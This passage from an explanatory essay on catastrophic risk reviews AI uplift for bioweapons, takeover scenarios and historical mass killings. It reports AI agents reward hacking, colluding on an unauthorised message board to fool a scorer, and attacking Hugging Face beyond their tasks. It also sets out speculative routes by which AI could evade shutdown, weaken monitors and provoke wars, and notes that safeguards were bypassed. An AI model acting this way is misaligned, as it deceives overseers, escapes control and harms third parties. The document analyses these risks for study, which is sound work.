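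Bleek finds this history both reassuring and worrying. Biological weapons turned out to be harder than people had feared, but the sect's own mistakes contributed about as much to its failure as that difficulty did. A more patient or better-advised group might get further.

### How much AI helps people without training

Aum had money and time but lacked skill, and AI might supply some of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of this so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus, using a harmless one. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

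Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they got stuck. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped a little, a good deal or not at all.

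So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial with these numbers would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Unlike an attacker, participants had a stocked laboratory provided and did not have to hide, find materials or combine the tasks into one project, but they also had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions.

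*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the participants' lack of manual skill was not the only problem. It also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

AI helps much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. *Artificial intelligence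 and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also found gains in planning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a sensitive virology experiment, compared with those using only the internet. Odds exaggerate the difference in probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have, or 2.7 times as many. The institute also says that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but it gives no success rates.

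In its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model's successor, released in November, still could not replace such experts. In one exercise with expert teams, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But graders have never given a report from these exercises more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

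A developer's judgement of its own product deserves some suspicion, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* recommends that Anthropic add new tests, larger human trials and independent assessments. The result also depends on which model is used for comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's model helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a reasonable way to measure what one release adds, but it can miss a large increase built up over many releases, even when no developer adds much. If ten releases in a row each helped 10% more than the one before, the last would help about 2.6 times as much as the model that preceded them all.

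At least some known cases of suspected misuse involve scientists. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the users were scientists. Trials on novices are weak evidence of how much AI would help scientists.

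### From a laboratory gain to billions of deaths

Small gains can add up when a project has many stages. If each of five stages has a 50% chance of success, the whole project has a 3% chance. If AI made each stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the project's chance would rise to 17%. But this assumes that AI helps equally at every stage, and a single stage where it doesn't help can still stop the whole project. For the three central tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 1.3 times, again with wide uncertainty.

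Even a group that completed every laboratory stage would not necessarily kill many people. Its weapon might cause an outbreak that dies out or is contained in one area, rather than a pandemic that spreads from person to person across continents. Even a pandemic would have to kill more than four billion people to count as a catastrophe in the sense used here. The agents that Aum worked on do not spread between people, so even a completely successful attack would have caused mass deaths only in the area where they were released.

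The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, a little under 3% of humanity. The share of humanity that a disease kills directly is the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. A disease that infected 80% of people would have to kill about 63% of them to kill half of humanity. If half of humanity avoided infection, no disease could directly kill most of humanity.

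The main reason to doubt that a small group could kill most of humanity with a biological weapon is that people would respond to the outbreak. People who saw many of their neighbours dying would stay at home, governments would close borders, and some islands and remote communities would escape. Scientists would work on vaccines and treatments, and they too would have AI to help them. The group would need a disease far worse than any pandemic on record, and it would have no safe way to test its design beforehand.

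Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply to part of this in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is poor protection. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further and imagines a doomsday cult member asking a superintelligence to design the disease. He admits that nobody knows whether a sufficiently terrible virus can exist, but thinks there is a considerable chance that one can. He adds that a very deadly pandemic would cause further deaths through war and failing infrastructure. If disease killed 20% of humanity, hunger and violence would have to kill three in eight of the survivors for the total to reach half.

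Jia and colleagues' argument mostly concerns the first two thresholds. Easier access to known methods makes an outbreak more likely, and perhaps a pandemic, but the third threshold probably requires something new. Anthropic thinks its models cannot yet replace the kind of expertise that would take. Nielsen's argument covers the third threshold, but it assumes an AI far more capable than those in any of the trials.

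A company might be better equipped than a cult to make a biological weapon. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies that no longer need outside workers or suppliers end up fighting their own governments. One company secretly develops a disease and a vaccine for its staff. In desperation, it releases the disease and tries to bargain with the vaccine, but this fails and most of humanity dies. The company's robots could do the skilled work that Aum failed at, and no other company or government has to agree. The company's motive is harder to believe, because releasing the disease would give every government on Earth a reason to attack a company that wanted safety.

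### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what would happen if destruction did become easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. His best-known example imagines physicists discovering that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. Real nuclear bombs require materials that are very hard to produce, but that was luck, since nobody knew it in the early 1930s.

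Such a discovery would endanger civilisation because states cannot currently stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to make all states cooperate, and a few of the world's billions of people would use the technology even if doing so greatly harmed them. The risk would rise quickly with the number of groups that could each cause a catastrophe alone. If a thousand such groups each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one in a given year, the annual risk would be about 9.5%. With 30,000 groups, it would be about 95%.

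Changing everyone's motives is hopeless at that scale, and stopping all research that might produce a black ball would be very hard. Bostrom therefore considers policing good enough to catch almost anyone who begins to prepare an attack. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. The policing would also have to be global, because a single country without it could shelter the attackers. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99% chance of policing well enough, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so would be 14%.

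Great-power rivalry does not protect against such an attack. Neither the United States nor China would want a cult to succeed, but mistrust could keep them from sharing intelligence or admitting each other's inspectors. Elites would have to coordinate to prevent the attack, which the group could carry out without their agreement.

Nielsen thinks the best reply to Bostrom is that societies usually deal with dangers as they arise. They could screen orders for genetic material, control laboratory equipment and rely on ordinary police and intelligence work, with AI to help. Nielsen expects this to work in the short term but doubts it always will, because technology sometimes advances suddenly. Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

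AI developers already apply some controls of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of its newest model has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for the version with fewer restrictions. But the UK AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Such progress does not help with models that anyone can download, because users can cheaply remove their safeguards. The institute thinks strong protections on the best models can still allow time to prepare defences before similar abilities become widely available.

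Global policing would create a power that others have good reason to fear. Critch and Tsimerman observe that omnicide can be prevented only if the power to prevent it exists somewhere, whether in one place or many. A system that could watch everyone and stop any small group could also find every dissident and stop any resistance. If AI did most of the watching, a few people could run the system, and whoever captured it would have what the owners of an automated army would want most. Like a world government, it would leave no rival state outside to object. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could entrench a despotic government.

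Whether global policing is worth its own risks depends on how likely small groups are to cause a catastrophe. Suppose they pose a 1% annual risk, and policing removes it but adds a 0.5% annual risk that its rulers turn on the population. Policing then raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century from 37% to 61%. If small groups pose only a 0.01% annual risk, the same policing lowers that chance from 99% to 61%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and people would have to build the system before a catastrophe gave them evidence.

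Some defences against disease avoid this choice. Better ventilation, stocks of good masks, early detection and faster vaccine production would all make a pandemic less deadly, and none of them requires watching what individuals do. A country could adopt most of them without waiting for its rivals, though they would not help against a bomb that anyone could build.

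## AI systems acting against the wishes of everyone in power

Unlike a doomsday cult's plot, a takeover by misaligned AI would not require any person to want the killing. People would still have to build the AI, run its computers and give it work, but they could do so for ordinary reasons while expecting it to obey.

In an *AI takeover*, as researchers use the term, AI systems end up with practically all power, against their developers' intentions. Even a complete takeover might leave most people alive, so it would not necessarily be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

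### Outnumbering humanity

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems would win if, for some reason, they cooperated to overthrow humanity. He assumes these systems can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. This is a much weaker assumption than in many accounts of takeover, which imagine a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody can counter.

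His answer depends on how many copies of an AI could run at once. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just finished training one can use the same computers to run many copies. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for a human-level system built around 2036, he calculated that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each. If they started at 300 million and doubled every year, they would outnumber people in less than five years.

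People could try to switch the AI systems off, so Karnofsky thinks the systems would look for computers that nobody could or would shut down. They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or appear to work normally for a company while using its servers for something else. From a safe base they could make robots and weapons until attacking them looked too dangerous. He admits that this is speculative, and each step would give people a chance to notice. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid attacking the government until they see a real chance of winning. Karnofsky makes a good case that human-level AI systems could be dangerous if they cooperated on this scale, but he does not try to show that they would.

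Competing AI systems could leave humans with no influence over the world if together they ran most of its industry, science and armed forces. No single AI would have to end up in charge, and the systems could compete as fiercely as nations at war. Humans wiped out the aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle, without a common plan. Farmers and hunters, many of them from nations at war with each other, reduced the species to one herd in Poland. The herd died out in 1627, even though Polish kings had protected it.

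### Whether the AI systems would have to cooperate

The necessity claim can also be made about AI systems instead of elites. If many companies and governments have capable AI, each might use its own to restrain the others'. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable reply to many stories about people misusing AI. But he argues that if the AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them, what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans.

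That is true, but it assumes the AI systems would all take the same side. Two systems from rival companies might both fail to do quite what their developers intended, yet have nothing else in common. Each might gain more by exposing the other's plot than by joining it.

Copies of one model are more likely to act together. Suppose a plot needs a thousand copies and each is 90% likely to join. If they decide independently, there is practically no chance that all of them will join. If they all reason the same way about the same situation, the chance stays at 90%. But a large plot also has many opportunities to leak. If each of 1,200 copies independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting a human, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 70%.

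### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened instead. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

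They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They quickly found a way to produce the answers anyway, but their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had never set up. They worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

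Nobody arranged this cooperation beforehand. One agent started the board to ask for help, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. A later arrival became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the board's assignments during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others, sometimes after another agent had pressed them to. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because it would help the shared project. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. The agents sometimes came into conflict, and during the week under investigation they never found a general way to fool the scorer.

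The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate in large numbers without prior coordination and against their developer's wishes, but much weaker evidence that AI systems from rival developers would do the same. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other main model. The agents were also all trying to fool the same scorer, so they had little reason to work against each other.

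The risk of a leak gave less protection than one might calculate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

These events fell far short of mass killing. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also depended on OpenAI's computers, and activity on the board fell sharply after many of their runs ended at about the same time on 12 July. The investigators do not know why the runs ended. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the records, although they thought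 the AI was often unreliable.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, compares the incident with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, and feels that it is "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She imagines agents establishing a hidden presence inside an AI company, drawing newer models into it and weakening the systems that monitor them. The company would hand over more and more of its work to these agents. By the time they controlled the development of future AI, governments and armies might depend on that AI. In August, she thought agents would probably be able to establish such a hidden presence within six months.

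One commenter listed ways such a takeover might end, including a robot coup and a biological attack, and noted that most would not be possible so soon. Another replied that Cotra's six-month figure referred only to the hidden presence. Her "50%" describes how the agents behaved, including how many cooperated and how ambitious and deceptive they were. The agents had made almost no progress towards controlling factories or weapons.

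### Why threats may not work on AI

Nuclear deterrence works, as far as it does, because states have cities to lose. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, asks what a misaligned AI has to lose, since it has no territory, population or industry that an enemy could hold hostage. People could threaten to shut it down, but that would work only if the AI expected them to do it and placed some value on its survival. The threat might fail if someone could copy the AI to another server in moments.

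The July incident supports his doubt. Several agents ended their own runs early in experiments that helped the other agents, so threatening to shut them down would probably have had little effect.

An AI that acquired property would have more to lose. The safe base in Karnofsky's scenario would contain servers and factories that an enemy could bomb. But by then the AI might be able to retaliate, and he expects people to hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

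Gunitsky thinks a government's relationship with its own army is a better comparison. A government needs an army strong enough to defend it, but that army could also overthrow it. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones, divide the chain of command and stop units from sharing information. These precautions make the army less likely to rebel but worse at fighting other states. Developers who restrict AI agents and isolate them from each other face a similar trade-off. In July the isolation failed. A government that feared a foreign rival would be tempted to weaken such restrictions further.

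States might still deter each other from building dangerous AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea that a superpower would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger its survival, rather than let a rival gain an overwhelming advantage. This is one of the more promising forms of the blocking claim, because rivalry would stop a dangerous AI before it was finished. But a foreign government would have to recognise the danger in time, and even OpenAI took a week to discover what its own agents had done.

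### How human rivalry could help or hinder a takeover

Rivals in a hurry may test their AI less carefully before relying on it, and may fail to respond together once something goes wrong. An AI that needed protection could offer its services to a government that was losing a war or falling behind economically, much as European conquerors found allies among peoples who had local enemies. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might make such a deal to defend their territory. The government would not have to want a takeover, since it might believe it was gaining a useful ally. Any other government that tried to shut the AI down would then have to confront that government too.

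An AI could also set rival states against each other. Nuclear strategists call a war between two nuclear powers *catalytic* if a third party deliberately provokes it. In their scenarios, the third party is usually a smaller state or an ally, but *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) argues that it could be an AI that earns money and pays for its own computers. If two nuclear powers began to regulate the computers it depended on, the AI might benefit from a crisis that distracted them, and could provoke one by, for instance, fabricating evidence that one side was preparing to attack. Panda also considers the possibility that an AI could lead to war without planning to, because a government might detect it in its networks during a crisis and wrongly conclude that the enemy controlled it.

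A divided world has no single government or army for an AI to capture. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each arsenal, its chance of getting all nine would be one in a billion, so rivalry between states would be excellent protection against an AI that had to disarm everyone. But the AI would have a 61% chance of getting at least one arsenal, which might be enough to start a war.

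The one-in-a-billion figure also depends on the arsenals having no shared weakness, such as the same equipment or AI model. A robotics paper from RAND, an American research organisation, raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

### What extinction would require

Another RAND team asked whether AI could cause human extinction at all. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out, and then tried to find a scenario that would prove the hypothesis wrong. It examined three threats:

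- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads.
- **Disease** was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
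- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without being caught.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. A catastrophe that killed just over half of humanity would require less.

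| What extinction would require of the AI | Would a lesser catastrophe require it too? |
|---|---|
| An aim of causing extinction | No. The deaths could be a side effect of some other aim |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Probably, unless it could trick people into using them |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough | Probably, though perhaps not for as long |
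| The ability to keep operating without people | No, unless the AI also had to survive |

The study is therefore better evidence against extinction than against the deaths of most people. Vermeer does not rule out extinction either, since he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

The last requirement matters most for an AI that pursues long-term aims. Its computers would need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, and people now run the power stations, mines and factories that supply them. An AI that killed those people too early would sooner or later stop working. It would have a strong reason to wait until robots could maintain the whole system, as would a government that wanted to do without its citizens. This dependence should give people time, but many companies and governments will be trying to end it because robots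 that can run a factory are profitable.

Existential Risk Observatory's LessWrong reply *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* and the discussion around it also object that the AI would not need to hurry once people had permanently lost control. It could make some people kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Isolated communities might survive a sudden pandemic, but the AI could attack them later.

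### How many people would die

An AI that could kill everyone might have no reason to do so. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction.

The largest danger is industrial expansion. AI systems with all the power might cover the land with factories or heat the oceans until people could no longer live there, without any particular wish to harm them. But sparing people would probably delay this expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach in space. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough to save them, although the survivors might have to live in shelters on a ruined planet.

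The notes put the chance of at least a slight preference for sparing people at perhaps 85%, and the chance that this preference would not be enough at about 20%. Together, these give roughly a 70% chance (85% × 80%) that people would be spared for this reason. After further adjustments, the notes estimate a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. They add about 4% for AI that actively aims to kill people and 5% for killing during the takeover itself.

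One commenter followed the same reasoning but put the chance that AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the estimate from 70% to 12%. The estimate therefore depends mainly on a guess about the motives of systems that nobody has built. Gunitsky warns that such percentages express how confident someone feels and should not be read like lottery odds.

An average death toll of half of humanity also leaves the chance of a catastrophe unclear. On Redwood Research's figures, about 35% of people die on average in the cases without extinction. If 35% died in every such case, none would count as a catastrophe, but if the deaths were concentrated in some of the cases, up to 70% of those cases could. The chance that a takeover would kill more than half of humanity could therefore be anywhere from 25%, which is the chance of extinction, to about 78%.

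Rivalry among the AI systems could make the deaths more likely. Several of them might each slightly prefer to keep people alive, but if they were competing to expand, any that slowed down to spare people could lose to the others. If they could agree to slow down together, they would all lose little by it. Cooperation would make it easier for the AI systems to overpower humanity, but it might also make them less likely to kill everyone afterwards.

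A weaker AI could also be dangerous. A very powerful system might take over while killing almost nobody, and might keep people alive for a time as useful allies. Human resistance would threaten a weaker system more, giving it more reason to kill many people. It might do so and still fail to take over. Redwood Research thinks that if many rogue systems existed, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass death, for example in a pandemic.

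## Mass killing in history: who had to agree, and whether rivals intervened

Long before AI, some states with dangerous rivals killed millions of people. If rivalry protects people, we would expect foreign powers to have sometimes objected in time to save the victims. Four historical cases, and statistical research on many more, suggest how often that has happened. Nobody in these cases killed most of humanity, and all the killers relied on human soldiers or overseers, so the cases are better evidence of how rivals behave than of how quickly an automated army could act.

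### The Americas after 1492

About 60 million people lived in the Americas when Columbus arrived in 1492, and only about six million Indigenous people remained by 1600. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) derives the first figure from 119 published regional estimates and puts the death toll at 54.5 million, or 90% of the population. That was roughly a tenth of humanity at the time, a larger share than either world war killed.

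Koch and colleagues weighted all published estimates equally, regardless of quality, and some scholars think the original population was much smaller. If six million people survived, the published totals for the hemisphere imply losses of 29% to 94%, though most imply at least 85%.

Most of the dead caught diseases from across the Atlantic, such as smallpox and measles. Such a disease often killed about 30% of a population with no previous exposure to it. If eight diseases each killed 30% of the people still alive, about 6% would remain, which is close to what happened. War, slavery and hunger added to the toll, partly because sick people could not bring in the harvest or nurse one another. Disease can therefore kill most of the people on two continents, but here it took many diseases and about a century.

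Nobody had to agree to the epidemics, and people at the time didn't understand them. They often spread ahead of the Europeans. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire in the late 1520s, several years before Francisco Pizarro arrived to conquer it, and reportedly killed 30% to 50% of its people.

The conquests required cooperation, but very little of it was between European powers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, although the Spanish governor of Cuba had tried to cancel his expedition. Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs, joined him after some initial fighting. When he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, most of his soldiers were Tlaxcalans and other local allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Rivalry among the peoples of Mexico helped Cortés, because each had more reason to fear its neighbours than a few hundred strangers.

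Spain and Portugal had agreed in 1494 to divide newly discovered lands between them, which gave Spain a freer hand in most of the Americas. But France, England and the Netherlands never accepted the division, and their rivalry with Spain did little to help the people already living in the Americas. English and Dutch publishers printed accounts of Spanish cruelty as propaganda, while their countries founded colonies whose settlers brought the same diseases. A treaty between the European empires might have limited slavery and war, but it could hardly have stopped the epidemics unless the empires had also stopped sending ships. An alliance between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs might have defeated Cortés, but it would not have stopped smallpox either.

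### The Congo Free State

In the Congo, rival powers did reach an agreement before the harm began. King Leopold II of Belgium wanted a colony, but his government did not. In the early 1880s, a private association he controlled claimed the Congo basin. Fourteen states met in Berlin between November 1884 and February 1885 to settle rules for trade and colonisation in Africa. Around the same time, most of them recognised the association's claim in separate treaties. In the conference's final act, the states promised free trade in the region and pledged to look after its inhabitants' welfare.

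Rivalry explains much of this agreement. Britain, France and Germany would each rather have a weak Belgian king control the Congo than either of the other two. Leopold had also promised France the first option on the territory if he gave it up, so France's rivals had a reason to keep him there.

From the 1890s, Leopold's officials and the companies he favoured forced villagers to collect wild rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough, and they burned villages and shot or mutilated people who resisted. Many more people died of hunger, exhaustion and disease. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of deaths range from about one million to more than ten million. The writer Adam Hochschild, whose book made the story widely known, puts the loss at about ten million people, half the population.

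The powers had agreed to recognise a colony, not to kill anyone. Many people might have died even without that agreement. One of the other powers would probably have taken the territory if Leopold had not, and French companies used similar methods in the neighbouring French Congo, where many people also died. But the agreement did keep out the governments best placed to interfere. For more than twenty years, no other power had troops in the Congo or a claim to it.

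Outside pressure eventually helped to end Leopold's rule. George Washington Williams, a Black American historian, published an open letter about the abuses in 1890, with little effect. Around 1900 Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships came back from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the workers and began campaigning against the abuses. The British consul Roger Casement confirmed the abuses in a 1904 report, and Leopold's own commission confirmed many of them the following year. In 1908 the Belgian parliament took the colony from him. Forced labour continued under Belgian rule, though the worst of the killing had stopped.

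Britain's motives were mixed. Missionaries and campaigners wanted to stop the cruelty, while British merchants resented Leopold's monopoly, which broke the promise of free trade. The Berlin agreement had at first protected Leopold, but it later helped both groups argue that he had violated the terms on which other states had recognised him. If inspectors had had the right to visit the Congo, the agreement might have protected its people much earlier.

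### Cambodia, 1975–79

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, captured Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975. They emptied the cities, forced people to work on the land and killed those they considered enemies. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, puts the number of victims at 1.9 to 3.5 million. Many other estimates are between 1.5 and 2 million, out of a population of almost eight million.

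In Cambodia, a few party leaders made the decisions. They did not need any foreign government's consent, and they were not united among themselves. *Genocidal Consolidation* (Van der Maat, 2020) notes that Pol Pot took especially large amounts of rice from the Northwest, a region associated with his rivals, and that people there starved as a result. He also purged senior members of his own party during the mass killing.

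Vietnam ended the Khmer Rouge's rule. The two countries' communists had once been allies, but from 1977 Cambodian forces raided Vietnamese border villages and massacred their inhabitants. Vietnam launched a full-scale invasion on 25 December 1978 and took Phnom Penh two weeks later. By then the Khmer Rouge had ruled for almost 45 months. If 1.9 million deaths had been spread evenly over that period, an invasion a year earlier would have saved about half a million people.

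Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, gives Cambodia as an example of mass killing that proved disastrous for the killers because it antagonised other states and encouraged them to intervene. Vietnam did overthrow the Khmer Rouge, but only after the killing had gone on next door for years, and it invaded to secure its border and install a friendly government. If the Khmer Rouge had killed only Cambodians, they might have stayed in power much longer.

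Rivalries among the larger powers made invading Cambodia both riskier and easier for Vietnam. China armed the Khmer Rouge as a counterweight to Vietnam, while the Soviet Union, by then China's enemy, supported Vietnam. China attacked northern Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it for the invasion. The United States and many other countries opposed Vietnam's occupation, and throughout the 1980s they helped the Khmer Rouge, or a coalition that included them, keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Harff lists Cambodia among the Cold War conflicts in which international rivalries "trumped humanitarian concerns".

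China was the Khmer Rouge's main supplier, so it probably had more influence over Pol Pot than anyone else outside Cambodia. If China and the Soviet Union had agreed to restrain their allies, they might have used that influence to reduce the killing. Or they might instead have settled only the border dispute, removing Vietnam's reason to invade.

### Rwanda, 1994

In April 1994 Rwanda's president, a member of the Hutu majority, died when someone shot down his plane. Hutu extremists took over the government and directed the killing of the Tutsi minority and of Hutu who opposed them. Harff puts the number of victims at between 500,000 and one million. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Rwanda Genocide* gives as many as one million, most of them Tutsi, over 100 days.

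The extremists needed local officials to cooperate, and forced them to. They murdered the prime minister, a moderate Hutu, on the first day. According to van der Maat, they also killed local Hutu officials who did not support the violence, and within two weeks the genocide had spread to every region the government controlled. In Butare, in the south, the head of the province largely prevented the killing until the government dismissed him, and large massacres began soon afterwards. His refusal delayed them by about two weeks, but he had no force of his own to keep the government out.

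Foreign governments knew a good deal about what was happening. The United Nations already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda, and their commander, Roméo Dallaire, had warned in January that an informant had described plans to kill Tutsi. After the killing began, French and Belgian soldiers flew in, evacuated foreign citizens and left. Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers after Rwandan soldiers murdered ten of them, and on 21 April the Security Council voted to reduce the force to about 270.

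In *Final Solutions*, a review of a book on mass killing, Stanton thinks that a force of roughly 5,500 heavily armed soldiers, with broad authority to act, could perhaps have averted the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman has argued that the killing was so fast that an American force sent once the genocide was clear would have arrived too late to save most of the victims. The peacekeepers already there could have acted sooner, but they lacked the numbers, weapons and permission to do much.

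Rivalry between great powers does not explain why they failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda. The United States had little at stake there, and had lost 18 soldiers in a battle in Somalia six months before the genocide. France is a partial exception, because it worried about losing influence in the region. It had supported the Hutu government against the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a largely Tutsi rebel army that had invaded from English-speaking Uganda in 1990. French troops returned in late June and protected some Tutsi, but many of the killers escaped through the zone the French controlled.

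The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army, ended the genocide by winning the civil war. JusticeInfo's *Rwanda the most judged genocide in history* dates the Front's capture of power to July 1994. But fear of the rebels had also helped the extremists recruit people to kill. The extremists had rejected a 1993 peace agreement that would have made the government share power with the rebels.

More coordination among outside powers would have helped only if they had agreed to send troops. When the Security Council coordinated in April, it agreed to withdraw most of the troops already there.

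### What makes mass killing more likely

Cambodia and Rwanda were at war or had just been at war, like most countries where governments have since committed genocide. Barbara Harff, a political scientist at the US Naval Academy, studied which wars and upheavals lead to genocide. The Central Intelligence Agency commissioned her study after President Clinton asked for ways to warn of genocide early. The study covered genocide against ethnic or religious groups and *politicide*, the mass murder of people for their political position.

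Harff compared 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Thirty-five of them led to genocide or politicide, and 91 did not. She looked at conditions a year before the killing started and used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each condition changes the odds. Six conditions mattered:

| Condition in a country already in upheaval | The odds of genocide or politicide are multiplied by |
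|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.5 |
| An earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.4 |
| Low trade with other countries | 2.6 |
| A ruling elite drawn mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.6 |
| A ruling ideology that justifies persecuting some group | 2.6 |
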